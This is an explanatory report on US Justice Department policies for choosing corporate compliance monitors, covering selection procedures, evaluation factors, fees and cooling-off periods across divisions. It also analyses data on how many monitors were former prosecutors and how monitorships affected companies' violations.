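Galeotti expressly replaced Benczkowski's and Polite's memoranda, along with the division's original one from 2009. He had no authority to withdraw Monaco's, because a Deputy Attorney General outranks the head of a division. No later Deputy Attorney General appears to have withdrawn her statement on presumptions by name, so it probably still formally applies to the cases that the 2026 policy leaves to prosecutors' discretion. But few prosecutors are likely to rely on it against the wishes of their current superiors. Morford's memorandum still applies, and as far as is known, Grindler's does too.

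The 2026 policy makes it uncertain whether Galeotti's 2025 memorandum still applies. According to Debevoise & Plimpton, the policy supersedes all "corporate enforcement policies" of individual components and US Attorneys' offices, which, read broadly, could include a division's rules on monitors. A narrower reading is more likely, because the policy specifies when a company will avoid a monitor but not how to decide the remaining cases or choose a monitor. Without the memorandum, the Criminal Division would have no detailed procedure for those decisions. The Department also listed the memorandum next to the new policy on its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page. This supports the narrower reading but is not conclusive, because the same page still listed a temporary amendment to the division's older self-reporting policy, which the new policy appears to have replaced.

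A reorganisation has since made it less clear whom the 2025 memorandum binds. In April 2026 the Department set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division alongside the Criminal Division. The new division took over the Criminal Division's work on tax and on healthcare, market, government and consumer fraud (Ropes & Gray, *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus*, 2026). In August the rest of the old Fraud Section became the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section, which remains in the Criminal Division and still handles foreign bribery, securities offences and other private fraud.

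Galeotti addressed his 2025 memorandum to Criminal Division personnel, so its text does not oblige the new division's prosecutors to follow it, though they may well do so out of habit. Healthcare fraud, procurement fraud and trade fraud are among his main examples of crimes that might justify a monitor, and the new division has sections or priorities for all three. In October Colin McDonald, who heads the division, issued a memorandum on corporate cases. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that it directs prosecutors to follow the Department's broader policies on corporate enforcement. The division's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee companies' compliance with their criminal settlements, according to Appel (2026), in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*. The division can therefore do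 some checking without a monitor, though a prosecutor reading reports in an office sees less than a monitor inside the company.

| Who handles the case | Rules on whether to impose a monitor |
|---|---|
| Criminal Division | Morford, the Justice Manual, Galeotti and the 2026 policy |
| National Fraud Enforcement Division | Morford, the Justice Manual and the 2026 policy. Galeotti may be a guide but does not clearly bind |
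| A US Attorney's office acting alone | Morford, the Justice Manual and the 2026 policy |
| Antitrust Division | Morford and its own policies, with the 2026 policy not covering certain antitrust violations |

The Department's Tax Division used to have its own *Monitor Selection Policy*, which is now in the Department's web archive.

Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026) reported on 4 December that new Department guidance explains how prosecutors will evaluate the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", the Department's term for advanced AI. Under all of the tests since 2018, a prosecutor's opinion of the compliance program has been one of the main factors in whether a company gets a monitor, so the guidance may affect those decisions even though it is not a rule about monitors.

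## How is a monitor chosen, step by step?

Once the head of the Criminal Division agrees that a company needs a monitor, the division's prosecutors follow the selection procedure in Galeotti's May 2025 memorandum. The company proposes candidates, and the prosecutors interview them and recommend one. A committee reviews the recommendation first, followed by the head of the division and then the Office of the Deputy Attorney General.

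Suppose instead that the water pump maker in the bribery example had an earlier bribery conviction and the losing bidders were American, so prosecutors decided to impose a monitor. The Criminal Division's procedure applies because that division still handles foreign bribery.

### The company's list

A settlement that requires a monitor should describe the monitor's required qualifications and duties, the length of the monitorship, and how the two sides will choose the monitor and, if necessary, a replacement. The two sides write these terms before there are any candidates, so the settlement is the first chance to ask for technical knowledge. Galeotti leaves it to prosecutors to decide which qualifications to ask for. In the pump case, they might ask only for experience with foreign bribery, or they could also ask for knowledge of how state water companies buy equipment.

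The company has 20 business days after signing to propose three to five candidates and say which one it prefers. (The memorandum's actual words are "within at least" 20 business days, which taken literally is both a deadline and a waiting period. Every Criminal Division memorandum on selection since 2009 has contained the phrase, and the sensible reading is a deadline.)

The company submits several signed certificates with the list. It promises not to employ or be affiliated with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Each candidate certifies that he or she has not been the company's employee, agent or representative in the past two years, and has no interest in the company and no relationship with it, its affiliates, or its staff and directors. A candidate whose clients have matters before the part of the Department choosing the monitor must notify those clients and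 either get a waiver from them or stop representing them in those matters.

Taken literally, the requirement of "no relationship" with any employee is hard to meet in a small industry. An engineer who has designed pumps for thirty years probably knows some of the company's engineers from earlier jobs or conferences. Polite's 2023 text had a footnote that called for a candidate to disclose such a relationship and for prosecutors to decide whether it was disqualifying. Galeotti's text omits it. Prosecutors would probably still overlook a trivial acquaintance, but a cautious company has a reason to leave the engineer off its list.

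### The six evaluation factors

The prosecutors and their supervisors interview every candidate. Galeotti tells them to consider six factors:

1. the candidate's general background, including education, professional experience, honours, licences, reputation and past experience as a monitor;
2. experience and expertise with the "particular area(s) at issue" in the case, and in applying it inside an organisation;
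3. objectivity and independence from the company;
4. whether the candidate has enough resources to do the job;
5. the candidate's proposal for doing it cheaply and without unnecessary burdens on the business;
6. anything else the prosecutors think relevant to the candidate's competence, given the monitor's tasks and the nature of the business.

Two of these items bear directly on expertise. Only one, experience with the "particular area(s) at issue", concerns a candidate's knowledge of the subject of the case, and Galeotti does not define "area". For the pump maker, it could mean foreign bribery law, public procurement or the pump business. A candidate who is excellent in one may know nothing about the others.

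Past experience as a monitor is a different kind of expertise from knowledge of the industry. Someone who has done the job knows how to plan a review, get documents from a reluctant manager and write a report that prosecutors can use. But prosecutors can treat monitoring experience as minor, because it is one entry in a long list of credentials.

Prosecutors can also consider technical knowledge under the fourth and sixth items. A lawyer who knows nothing about pumps can promise to hire an engineer, and prosecutors can give the lawyer credit for that because the Department now treats the whole team as the monitor. They can also decide that the case calls for someone who can read an engineering specification. But the factors have no weights and none sets a minimum, so prosecutors could follow the list faithfully and still recommend a candidate with no knowledge of the industry.

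### The recommendation and the vote

The prosecutors explain their choice in a recommendation memorandum. It covers the case, the reasons for a monitor, the chosen candidate's qualifications, any arguments against the choice, the other candidates and, since 2025, an initial assessment of the likely cost.

Each prosecutor involved also signs a certificate about conflicts of interest. Lanny Breuer, who led the Criminal Division in 2009, attached a form for this to the division's first selection memorandum, which is reprinted with Delery's *Statement of Principles for Selection of Corporate Monitors in Civil Settlements* (2016). On the form, the prosecutor certifies that the choice will not affect his or her finances, and discloses any close personal or political relationship with the monitor. A prosecutor with such a relationship can still take part if an ethics official decides that doing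 so would break no rule. One of the rules covers people the prosecutor has worked for within the past year. A former boss who left the Department three years ago would fall outside that rule, though the prosecutor might still have to disclose a close friendship. Galeotti cites the same conflict rules.

The Standing Committee then votes on the recommendation. Under the 2025 memorandum it has four members:

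- the principal deputy to the head of the division, who chairs it;
- the deputy who supervises the section that brought the case;
- the chief of that section;
- the division's deputy ethics official.

The committee has no seat reserved for a technical specialist. In a joint case the chair may invite leaders of the partner offices, but they are likely to be prosecutors too. The committee can interview candidates and could presumably ask an engineer for an opinion, though the memorandum doesn't suggest it. The committee is also a limited outside check, because prosecutors must confer with their supervisors before making a recommendation, so the section chief will often have helped to shape it.

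If the committee accepts the candidate, the papers go to the head of the division. Under Morford's rule, which still applies, no division head may choose or veto a monitor alone. The head therefore records agreement or disagreement and forwards the papers to the Office of the Deputy Attorney General, which must approve every monitor.

| Who objects | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The prosecutors or their supervisors | They ask the company for another name, due within 20 business days |
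| The Standing Committee | The prosecutors recommend someone else from the company's list or ask the company for new names |
| No majority on the Standing Committee | The papers go to the head of the division with a note of the split |
| The head of the division | With the committee's approval, the prosecutors may recommend someone else from the list or ask for new names |
| The Office of the Deputy Attorney General | The same, with the approval of both the committee and the head of the division |

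Before 2025, if the Deputy Attorney General's office rejected a candidate, prosecutors went back to the company for another. They can now turn to a runner-up, which is quicker.

The company proposes the replacement after almost every kind of rejection. The one exception, in a footnote, applies when the company seems unwilling or unable to find acceptable candidates and the delay is harming the settlement or the monitorship. Prosecutors can then look for candidates themselves, in consultation with the committee, and give the company a list "for consideration". So a prosecutor who wants an engineer for the pump case can reject the lawyers the company proposes and ask for an engineer, but cannot easily propose one.

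The two sides should try to finish within 60 business days of signing, or twelve weeks. Galeotti's predecessors wrote "sixty (60) days", presumably meaning calendar days, which left too little time if prosecutors rejected a candidate. If a company took its full four weeks to propose candidates, prosecutors rejected one the same day, and the company took another four weeks to replace that person, only four days would remain for interviews, a vote and two more reviews. Under the 2025 timetable, four weeks would remain. The extra time matters most in a specialised field, where the first list is more likely to include people who are unqualified or have conflicts of interest. In both versions the period is a target, and prosecutors can give the company more time to find a replacement.

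The prosecutors keep the recommendation memorandum in the case file, and the committee's chair keeps a copy. Nobody has to publish it or the company's list, so outsiders can't easily tell whether companies propose domain experts who are not chosen, or never propose them.

### Fees and budgets

Morford left fees to the company and the monitor. Galeotti's memorandum requires every settlement that imposes a monitor to cap the monitor's hourly rates. It gives no figure, so the two sides must set one in each case. The total cost must also be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the profits of the business involved, and the company's present size and risks.

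The monitor submits a budget for the whole monitorship with the first work plan, showing how many people will work on it and for how many hours. Before each phase of the review, the monitor submits an updated estimate, which the Criminal Division must approve before the work can start. To be paid more than the approved amount, the monitor must show that the extra work is necessary and get the division's written permission in advance. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the limits on cost and these meetings among the memorandum's most notable changes.

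The budget probably limits a monitor's total fees more than the cap on hourly rates does. A team of ten people who each bill 120 hours a month at a capped rate of $800 costs $960,000 a month. A cap on hourly rates would not by itself have limited the flat $750,000 a month that Zimmer paid for the senior leadership of Ashcroft's firm, but a prosecutor reviewing a budget could have asked what the money was for.

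The new rules favor monitors who already know the industry, because they need fewer paid hours to learn it and can offer a lower budget. But the cap presumably applies to the team's engineers as well as its lawyers, since "monitor" covers the whole team, and specialists who can earn more elsewhere may turn the work down. A monitor who finds an unexpected technical problem halfway through will also have to persuade prosecutors that hiring another specialist is necessary.

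### Permission to do it differently

The Standing Committee can approve a departure from the procedure and can ask for a written request. Galeotti gives the example of the Criminal Division using a US Attorney's Office's process when the two work on a case together.

He does not list the permitted departures, so prosecutors could ask, for example, to advertise the post or to have engineers from another agency assess the candidates. The committee could not waive Morford's safeguards for DPAs and NPAs, because a more senior office had issued them.

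*Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018), Benczkowski's memorandum, also noted that a court could modify the selection process for a settlement filed with it. Polite kept that note, but Galeotti left it out. The omission probably changes little, because a memorandum to prosecutors can't change a judge's powers.

### How the procedure changed between 2009 and 2025

Most of the present procedure dates from Breuer's 2009 memorandum. Morford had allowed more than one selection method, but Breuer limited the Criminal Division to one, in which the company proposes three candidates. US Attorneys kept more leeway, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Morford Memo Morphed*. Breuer also created the Standing Committee and the recommendation memorandum, and wrote five of the six evaluation factors. He kept Morford's one-year cooling-off period.

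In 2018 Benczkowski extended the procedure to plea agreements and doubled the cooling-off period to two years. He added the certificate about a candidate's other clients and barred people who had worked for the company in the previous two years. Breuer had asked only whether a candidate was a current employee or agent. Benczkowski also changed "experience" with the area at issue to "experience and expertise", the only change to that factor in sixteen years. He defined neither word, so it is hard to see what difference the change made.

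Monaco's 2022 memorandum affected monitor selection mainly by requiring every part of the Department that settles corporate criminal cases to have a public selection process, either its own or one it borrowed. Several policies appeared within months.

Polite's 2023 revision treated the whole team as the monitor, which he said had been the division's practice since at least 2018. This most affected the cooling-off period, which he raised to three years and applied to the monitor's firm and everyone who had helped. Candidates had to promise that none of these people would discuss future work with the company without the division's consent. He also let prosecutors reject candidates simply because they were "not satisfied" with them, whereas Benczkowski had mentioned only a lack of qualifications. Galeotti kept the "not satisfied" standard.

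Polite also wrote that selections should reflect the Department's commitment to "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Similar wording had appeared in individual settlements since at least April 2018, when the electronics company Panasonic Avionics signed one. Galeotti removed the diversity wording in 2025 and kept only the ban on unlawful discrimination, which had been a footnote in Benczkowski's version. None of these provisions concerned a candidate's profession, so prosecutors could comply while considering only lawyers.

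| Memorandum | Who proposes names | Cooling-off period | Committee | Main changes to selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morford, 2008 | Either side, at least three where practicable | At least one year | At least three members | First written rules |
| Breuer, 2009 | The company, three | At least one year | Four members | One method for the whole division |
| Benczkowski, 2018 | The company, three | At least two years | Three members | Plea agreements, "expertise", checks on recent employment and clients |
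| Polite, 2023 | The company, three | At least three years, including the firm and team | Three members | Whole team treated as the monitor, diversity language added |
| Galeotti, 2025 | The company, three to five | At least two years | Four members | Fee cap and budget, cost as a factor, diversity language removed |

Galeotti cut the cooling-off period by a year and may also have narrowed who it covers. His definition of "monitor" still includes the monitor's team, but the company's promise no longer mentions the monitor's firm. A company could perhaps hire a partner at the monitor's law firm who had not worked on the monitorship, depending on how prosecutors read "affiliated with". The list of required certificates also omits the candidates' own promise about future work.

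A long cooling-off period protects the monitor's independence, but it is harder on a domain expert than on a lawyer. Under Polite's rule, an engineer who served a three-year monitorship gave up a possible employer for six years, counting the monitorship itself. Under Galeotti's, the total is five. That is a serious sacrifice in an industry with four or five large companies, whereas a partner in a large law firm has many other clients. The shorter period makes the job somewhat more attractive to the engineer but weakens the safeguard.

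### Other prosecutors' policies

In response to Monaco's instruction, a group of US Attorneys wrote a policy for all their offices, *Monitor Selection for Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2023). It resembles Polite's. The expertise factor is the same, and prosecutors must consider the qualifications of any team a candidate has. The committee consists of three to five senior prosecutors, including the office's ethics adviser. The cooling-off period is three years, but a US Attorney can waive it for the monitor's firm and team, though not for the monitor, if the ethics adviser agrees and the reasons are put in writing. A waiver could help a monitor recruit engineers who don't want to lose a future client. The policy also lets a US Attorney reject the committee's candidate, with written reasons, which is slightly at odds with Morford's ban on vetoing a monitor unilaterally.

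The Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price-fixing and similar crimes, revised its policy in January 2025. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) calls for three candidates. It uses the same wording about experience in the "particular area(s) at issue" but omits the part about applying that experience in an organisation. The cooling-off period is typically two years, but prosecutors can set a different one in the settlement. Three officials vote, none of them a technical specialist. They must record any departure from the procedure in writing.

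The Tax Division's policy also included the standard expertise factor, a three-member committee, and a two-year cooling-off period that covered the monitor's firm and team.

Prosecutors in the Environmental Crimes Section, who handle pollution and wildlife cases, ask for much more expertise. The first version of their selection process, *Court-Appointed Monitor Selection Process in Environmental Crimes Section Cases* (2022), applied only to monitors in cases that ended in a conviction. *Monitor Selection Process* (2023) extended it to DPAs and NPAs, which the section rarely uses.

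Under the 2023 version, the settlement or judgment should state the minimum qualifications and areas of expertise a monitor needs. Candidates then describe their own and their team's experience in up to nine areas, including the company's industry, environmental law, compliance programs, information technology and "any other relevant specialized technical knowledge". Two of the other areas are previous work as a monitor and experience advising a company that was dealing with one. Candidates also submit a plan, a list of personnel and a budget before selection, whereas the full budget comes later in the Criminal Division's process.

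Environmental prosecutors must also veto or object to a candidate who lacks the experience, expertise or resources for the job. On paper, this is the firmest minimum standard in any of the criminal policies covered here. They must do the same if a candidate's business or close personal ties to the company or the government create an appearance of favouritism. In the Criminal Division, the certificate that candidates sign covers ties to the company, while ties to the government come up mainly through the prosecutors' own certificates and the check on clients.

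Even so, the lead trial lawyer, the section's deputy chief and its professional responsibility officer judge all this. They get much better information about a candidate's technical background than their colleagues elsewhere, but they have no specialist to help them assess it.

Delery, then Acting Associate Attorney General, the Department's third-ranking official, addressed that problem in 2016, but only for civil settlements. He wrote that screening committee members should preferably have experience in the subject matter. The parties could invite public applications, and Department lawyers could ask the agency they represented to recommend candidates, particularly where it had technical expertise. With approval from the head of their office, the lawyers could also propose their own list if they found someone uniquely qualified. All of these steps are optional in civil cases, and most would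 be easy to copy in criminal ones.

| Policy | What it asks about expertise | Who reviews the candidates | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Division, 2025 | The "particular area(s) at issue" | Four division officials | At least two years |
| US Attorneys' Offices, 2023 | The same, with the team's qualifications | Three to five senior prosecutors | At least three years, with waivers for the firm and team |
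| Antitrust Division, 2025 | The same, without the organisational part | Three division officials | Typically two years |
| Tax Division, archived | The same, with the team's qualifications | Three division officials | At least two years |
| Environmental Crimes Section, 2023 | Up to nine areas, including industry and technical knowledge, with a duty to reject the unqualified | A trial lawyer, a deputy chief and a professional responsibility officer | At least two years |

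### Which selection policies still apply?

The answer depends partly on which earlier policies the Department-wide policy of March 2026 replaced. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026) says it replaced a set of voluntary self-disclosure frameworks that offices had adopted since 2022. Rules for choosing a monitor are a different kind of document, which further supports the view that Galeotti's memorandum survived. The same reasoning applies to the US Attorneys' and environmental policies.

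The US Attorneys' policy was still on one office's website in August 2026, with the three-year cooling-off period and the diversity language unchanged. Prosecutors probably ignore the diversity language now, but the three-year period is more likely to matter. If it still applies, a company that settles with a US Attorney's Office alone must wait a year longer to hire or otherwise work with its former monitor than a company that settles with the Criminal Division over the same crime.

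The Antitrust Division's memorandum is the most likely to still be in force, because the 2026 policy does not cover antitrust matters and nothing appears to have replaced the memorandum. The environmental policy does not seem to have a later version either. The Tax Division's policy is probably no longer in force, because the Department has archived it and moved the criminal tax work elsewhere.

The National Fraud Enforcement Division does not appear to have published its own selection policy. Until its prosecutors write one or adopt Galeotti's, a company that settles a healthcare or procurement fraud case with them can't be sure how many candidates to propose, how long it has to find them, or whether anyone will cap the fees.

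## How many monitors are former prosecutors, and do they get better results?

Most corporate monitors have been former prosecutors or other former Justice Department lawyers. The share ranges from 55 to 72 percent in published counts, depending on the years covered and the definition used. Nobody has shown that these monitors do better or worse than other monitors. The main statistical study found that companies break fewer laws while a monitor is in place, but it provided little evidence about which monitors work best, and its data on monitors' careers did not include technical expertise.

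### Counts up to 2009

Corporate Counsel (2007), a magazine for in-house lawyers, looked at the 28 agreements involving monitors that the Department had signed since 1994. At least 17 of the 25 monitors were former federal prosecutors. Only two, a business school professor and a retired Air Force general, seem to have come from outside law and financial regulation.

The magazine's table labels 14 people as former US prosecutors and one as a former assistant attorney general, for a total of 15. The other two are probably Frederick Lacey and Herbert Stern, whom the table lists as former judges. Both had been the US Attorney for New Jersey before becoming judges. Monitors tend to have had long careers, so a count of former prosecutors depends on which of their past jobs it includes.

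The Department also released figures showing that it had appointed 30 former government officials as monitors, 23 of whom had been prosecutors, according to ABA Journal's *Twenty-three Ex-Prosecutors Selected as Corporate Monitors*. Without the total number of monitors, these figures don't show what share were former prosecutors.

The GAO's figure of 23 out of 42 counts monitors who had once worked for the Department, in jobs ranging from assistant US attorney to Attorney General. Of the other 19, Larence reported that 13 had never worked there and four were consulting or technical firms rather than individuals. The auditors could not trace the careers of the last two. Former Department employees made up 55 percent of all 42 monitors, or 64 percent of the 36 individuals whose careers the auditors could trace.

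On average, these people had left the Department 13 years before becoming monitors. The gap ranged from one year to more than 30, and five had left within the previous three years. Eight of the 23 had once worked in the office overseeing the settlement, but they had been gone for almost 15 years on average. A lawyer who left that long ago has had time to learn an industry, but the GAO did not record whether any of them had.

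The 13 monitors who had never worked for the Department had broadly similar backgrounds to those who had. Six had worked for state or local government, for example as prosecutors in a district attorney's office. Three had worked for other federal agencies, three had worked only in private law firms, two were former judges, two had been military lawyers and one was a full-time professor. Some had done more than one of these jobs. The categories do not include engineering, science or running a business.

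The GAO also asked 13 companies what they thought of monitors with a Department background. Five said that such a background, or ties to someone at the Department, could make a monitor less independent, and eight disagreed. None of the five could point to such a problem with its own monitor. Two of the eight companies whose monitor had worked at the Department had concerns, compared with three of the five whose monitor had not. The sample is small, and companies that liked former officials may have been more likely to choose one. Five companies that took part in the selection said they had wanted Department experience, along with knowledge of the area of law they had broken. Larence mentioned no company that had wanted someone from its own industry, although the auditors were mainly asking about experience at the Department.

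### Former prosecutors and former Department employees

Former prosecutors and former Department employees overlap but are not the same group. A former district attorney may never have worked for the Department, and a former lawyer from the Department's Civil Division may never have prosecuted anyone. If all 23 former Department employees in the GAO's count and all six monitors from state and local government had been prosecutors, former prosecutors would have made up 81 percent of the monitors with known careers. The true figure is probably lower, but it could easily be above 64 percent, the share who had worked for the Department.

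Complaints of favouritism concern monitors' ties to the Department, so a count of former Department employees is better evidence for them than a count of all former prosecutors. The case for hiring former prosecutors rests mostly on their skill at investigating, and there the broader count is better evidence. A former district attorney, for example, has that skill but may have no ties to the Department.

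### The missing names

Garrett, the law professor who testified in 2008, kept his own list of settlements. According to the University of Virginia, where he taught, more than half of the monitor positions had gone to former federal prosecutors. He was more cautious the next year, telling the House subcommittee in *Transparency and Integrity in Corporate Monitoring* (Garrett, 2009) only that "many" of the monitors whose names were public had been prosecutors.

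He had good reason to be cautious, because the Department did not publish most of the names. His working list, printed in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Monitors Missing in Action* (2012), covered 74 agreements with monitors since 2001, but he could name the monitor in only 39. Readers sent in more names, and by January 2013 he was still missing 28.

Gaps of that size leave a lot of room for error. If, for example, 30 of the 46 monitors he could then name were former prosecutors (65 percent), the share among all 74 could be anywhere from 41 percent, if none of the 28 missing monitors had been a prosecutor, to 78 percent, if all of them had. The named monitors may also be unrepresentative, because a former US Attorney who becomes a monitor is more likely to get into the newspapers than an accountant who does.

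### Data after 2019

The Department first published the names of all active monitors in Fraud Section cases on 14 April 2020, as Vinson & Elkins' *Monitoring Corporate Monitors* reported. A later version of the list, the Department's *Monitorships*, also includes past monitorships. It gives each monitor's name, company and year of appointment, but no career history, and it omits monitors in cases brought by other parts of the Department, such as those at Binance and TD Bank.

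The list shows eight monitorships that began between 2020 and 2025. Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One* counts five Fraud Section monitorships imposed in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. The 2025 monitorship was at the shipbuilder Austal USA, which had agreed to plead guilty in 2024, so it does not contradict Tonolli's figures for 2025 settlements. Even with full biographies, eight cases could not show much of a trend, since each one makes up more than 12 percent of the total.

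There seems to be no newer count of monitors' careers across the Department. Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke law professor who studies monitorships, wrote in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that selection "remains heavily skewed toward lawyers and former prosecutors", even where the underlying failure involved engineering or finance. She is probably right, but this is an expert's judgment unsupported by new figures.

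The best figure for the 2010s comes from *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023). The researchers identified 57 of the 59 monitors at listed companies in settlements from 2001 to 2019, and found that 72 percent were former prosecutors.

| Source | Period | Monitors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Counsel | 1994 to August 2007 | 25 | At least 68% former federal prosecutors |
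| Larence | 1993 to September 2009 | 42, including four firms | 55% former Department employees, or 64% of individuals with known careers |
| University of Virginia (Garrett's count) | Not stated | Not stated | More than half of positions to former federal prosecutors |
| Gallo and colleagues | 2001 to 2019 | 57, at listed companies only | 72% former prosecutors |

Former prosecutors hold most of the posts in every count in the table, though the counts are not independent because they share many of the same monitors. The difference between 55 and 72 percent can't be read as a rise, because the counts use different definitions and cover different companies. Showing that the selection process favours former prosecutors would also require data on who else applied or was available, which the counts don't include.

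### Do companies break fewer laws with a monitor?

A former prosecutor may know a lot about compliance and, as an outsider, may be harder for managers to win over. But a former prosecutor may also know too little about the company to improve how it runs. A company that already fears prosecution might reform without any monitor.

Gallo and colleagues tested this with 193 DPAs and NPAs that the Department signed with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Of these agreements, 59 required a monitor. The researchers counted each company's violations in Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. They left out one coal company with 3,840 violations. The remaining companies had 8,820 violations from 2000 to 2019, with a mean of 46 and a median of 20 per company.

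The researchers could not compare companies with and without monitors directly, because prosecutors impose monitors in worse cases. The monitored companies paid larger penalties, and 78 percent of them had to change their boards, compared with 40 percent of the others. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how each group changed over time. They divided each company's history into the years up to the crime, the years between the crime and the settlement, the term of the agreement (when a monitor is normally in place), and the years afterwards.

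To illustrate the method, suppose the monitored companies averaged 4 violations a year before the agreement and 3.6 during it, while the unmonitored companies went from 4 to 4.5. If the monitored companies had followed the same path, they would also have averaged 4.5. Their 3.6 is 20 percent lower, so the estimated effect of the monitor is a 20 percent reduction. The real model also adjusted for lasting differences between companies, changes that affected every company in a given year, and factors such as size and profitability.

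The researchers found 18 to 25 percent fewer violations while the monitor was there, based on main estimates of −0.193 to −0.288 on a logarithmic scale. They found no significant reduction after the monitor left.

The absolute effect is smaller than the paper suggests. Gallo and colleagues estimate 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they apply the percentage reduction to all 46 violations over 20 years. The average monitorship lasted 31 months. If violations were spread evenly over the 20 years, a company would have about six in that time, and a monitor would prevent one to one and a half of them.

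### How good is the evidence?

Monitored companies' improvement ended when the monitors left, which makes it more likely that the monitors caused it. If something else had caused it, such as a new chief executive, there would be no obvious reason for it to end then. The two groups also had similar trends in violations before the settlements.

The result held in several checks. Gallo and colleagues reweighted the unmonitored companies to resemble the monitored ones in penalties and required reforms, which gave a slightly larger effect of 25 to 32 percent. They also matched companies whose settlements contained similar wording about compliance. They calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

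Another possibility is that regulators relax when they know a monitor is on site, and so catch fewer violations even though just as many occur. The researchers found no significant fall in Environmental Protection Agency inspections during monitorships. This is evidence against that possibility at one agency, but the database covers 46 others.

A bigger weakness is that most of the violations the study counts are of kinds that no monitor was appointed to address. Employment offences made up 37 percent of violations and environmental offences 25 percent, but none of the 59 monitors was appointed because of either. Nearly half of the monitors (27) were in foreign bribery cases, yet foreign bribery made up only 2 percent of the violations. A monitor who ended all bribery at a company but changed nothing else would barely affect the result. The researchers defend the broad measure by pointing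 out that the Department now considers all of a company's past misconduct. That is fair, but the measure is mostly evidence of whether monitors make companies more law-abiding in general, and much weaker evidence of whether they fix the problem they were appointed to fix.

The sample also excludes private companies and plea agreements, so the findings may not carry over to either.

To try to explain the temporary fall in violations, Gallo and colleagues used software to measure how often executives said words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on calls with investors. They treated this as a sign of the company's norms. During the monitorship, the scores of monitored companies rose by roughly a quarter relative to the others.

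The paper concludes that this improvement did not last, but its estimates leave that unclear. The estimated gain after the monitor left was 0.27 to 0.34 points, slightly more than the 0.26 to 0.31 points during the monitorship, but the later estimate was much less precise and so not statistically significant. The data therefore don't establish whether the norms stayed better or got worse again. The measure also has a more basic problem. Investors are likely to ask about compliance when a company has a monitor, and executives can hardly answer without using the word.

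### The costs in money and patents

Gallo and colleagues put the average cost of a monitorship at $30 million to $50 million, including the monitor's team, or about 2 percent of a company's annual net income. They mention one that reportedly cost $130 million. They estimate that the lead monitor earns $8 million to $10.7 million, assuming full-time work for 31 months at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour, but probably few senior lawyers work full time on one monitorship.

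The estimate for the whole team may also be too high. It comes from press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers, and expensive monitorships get more coverage. The eight companies that told the GAO their total costs reported between $200,000 and $38.7 million, with a median of $4.8 million. Those monitorships were earlier and some of the companies were small, so the typical cost for a large company today could be well above that median.

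After the monitor left, monitored companies applied for fewer patents than unmonitored ones. The paper gives the difference as 43 patents, but the coefficient in its table corresponds to 43 percent, which is probably the intended figure. The estimated value of the patents, based on how the stock market reacted to them, was 56 percent lower. Monitored companies also spent less on research during the monitorship, which might explain the later fall in patents.

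Gallo and colleagues suggest that monitors make companies more cautious. This is possible, but all three results were significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. The study did not look at whether any such effect is smaller when the monitor understands the company's products and can tell a risky experiment from a breach of the rules.

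### Does it matter who the monitor is?

The 57 monitors in the study had similar backgrounds. Seventy-two percent had been prosecutors, 86 percent had a law degree, 33 percent had clerked for a federal judge and 23 percent had taught law. They averaged 27 years of legal experience. A quarter had been monitors before. That fits the account of Michael Cherkasky, who has held several monitorships. He said in Bloomberg Law's *Luck, Ties Drive Lucrative Big Law Corporate Monitoring for U.S* (2022) that a few people kept getting appointed and it was hard for anyone else to become a monitor.

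Gallo and colleagues tested whether any of these characteristics were associated with better results. Among the monitored companies only, they compared changes in norms scores between, for example, those with a former prosecutor as monitor and the rest. A lasting improvement was associated with having a monitor who had done the job before and with a longer monitorship. Being a former prosecutor had no significant association with the scores.

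It would be easy to conclude that experience matters and a prosecutor's background doesn't. The evidence is too weak for either claim.

Both positive results were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the researchers listed 12 characteristics. If they tested all 12 and none had a real effect, the chance of two or more reaching that level would still be about one in three, assuming the tests were independent. The estimated lasting gain from an experienced monitor is also implausibly large, at nearly nine-tenths of the average company's score.

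Companies that went on to have long monitorships were already improving, relative to those with short ones, between the crime and the settlement, before any monitor had arrived. This was by far the most statistically significant result of the group. Something else about these companies or their cases probably explains at least part of the result for longer monitorships.

When the researchers used violations instead of norms as the measure, none of the characteristics, including experience, made a significant difference. They warned in a footnote that this test might have been too weak to find an effect, because it covered few companies and violations are a crude measure.

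The study's test of former prosecutors is also weak. It compared 41 of them with 16 other monitors, and the paper does not report the size of the estimated difference or its margin of error. Even if former prosecutors were quite a bit better or worse than other monitors, the test might well miss it.

### Would domain experts do better?

The study cannot answer this because it does not measure technical or industry expertise. Its closest measure is whether a monitor has a law degree, and about eight of the 57 do not. But someone without a law degree could be an accountant or a general management consultant with no special knowledge of the company's business, and a lawyer could have spent 20 years advising drug manufacturers. Eight people would also be too few for a useful comparison, since the study could barely detect an association for the 14 previous monitors.

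The mix of cases also makes it harder to tell whether former prosecutors get better results. Only two of the 59 monitorships were for breaches of export controls, and two for drug or medical offences, so any average would mostly reflect bribery and financial cases. In a bribery case, the most useful expertise may well be in tracing payments and interviewing evasive managers, which many former prosecutors have. Even if they were excellent monitors on average, we would learn little about how well they handle a case that depends on whether a piece of equipment is safe.

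Garrett argued in 2009 that a monitor who supervises a compliance program needs "strong familiarity with the industry", and that former prosecutors do not always have it, especially if they recently left government. He did not want to exclude them, because their skills can be valuable to both the company and the Department. His argument is sensible, but he had no data comparing the results of different kinds of monitor.

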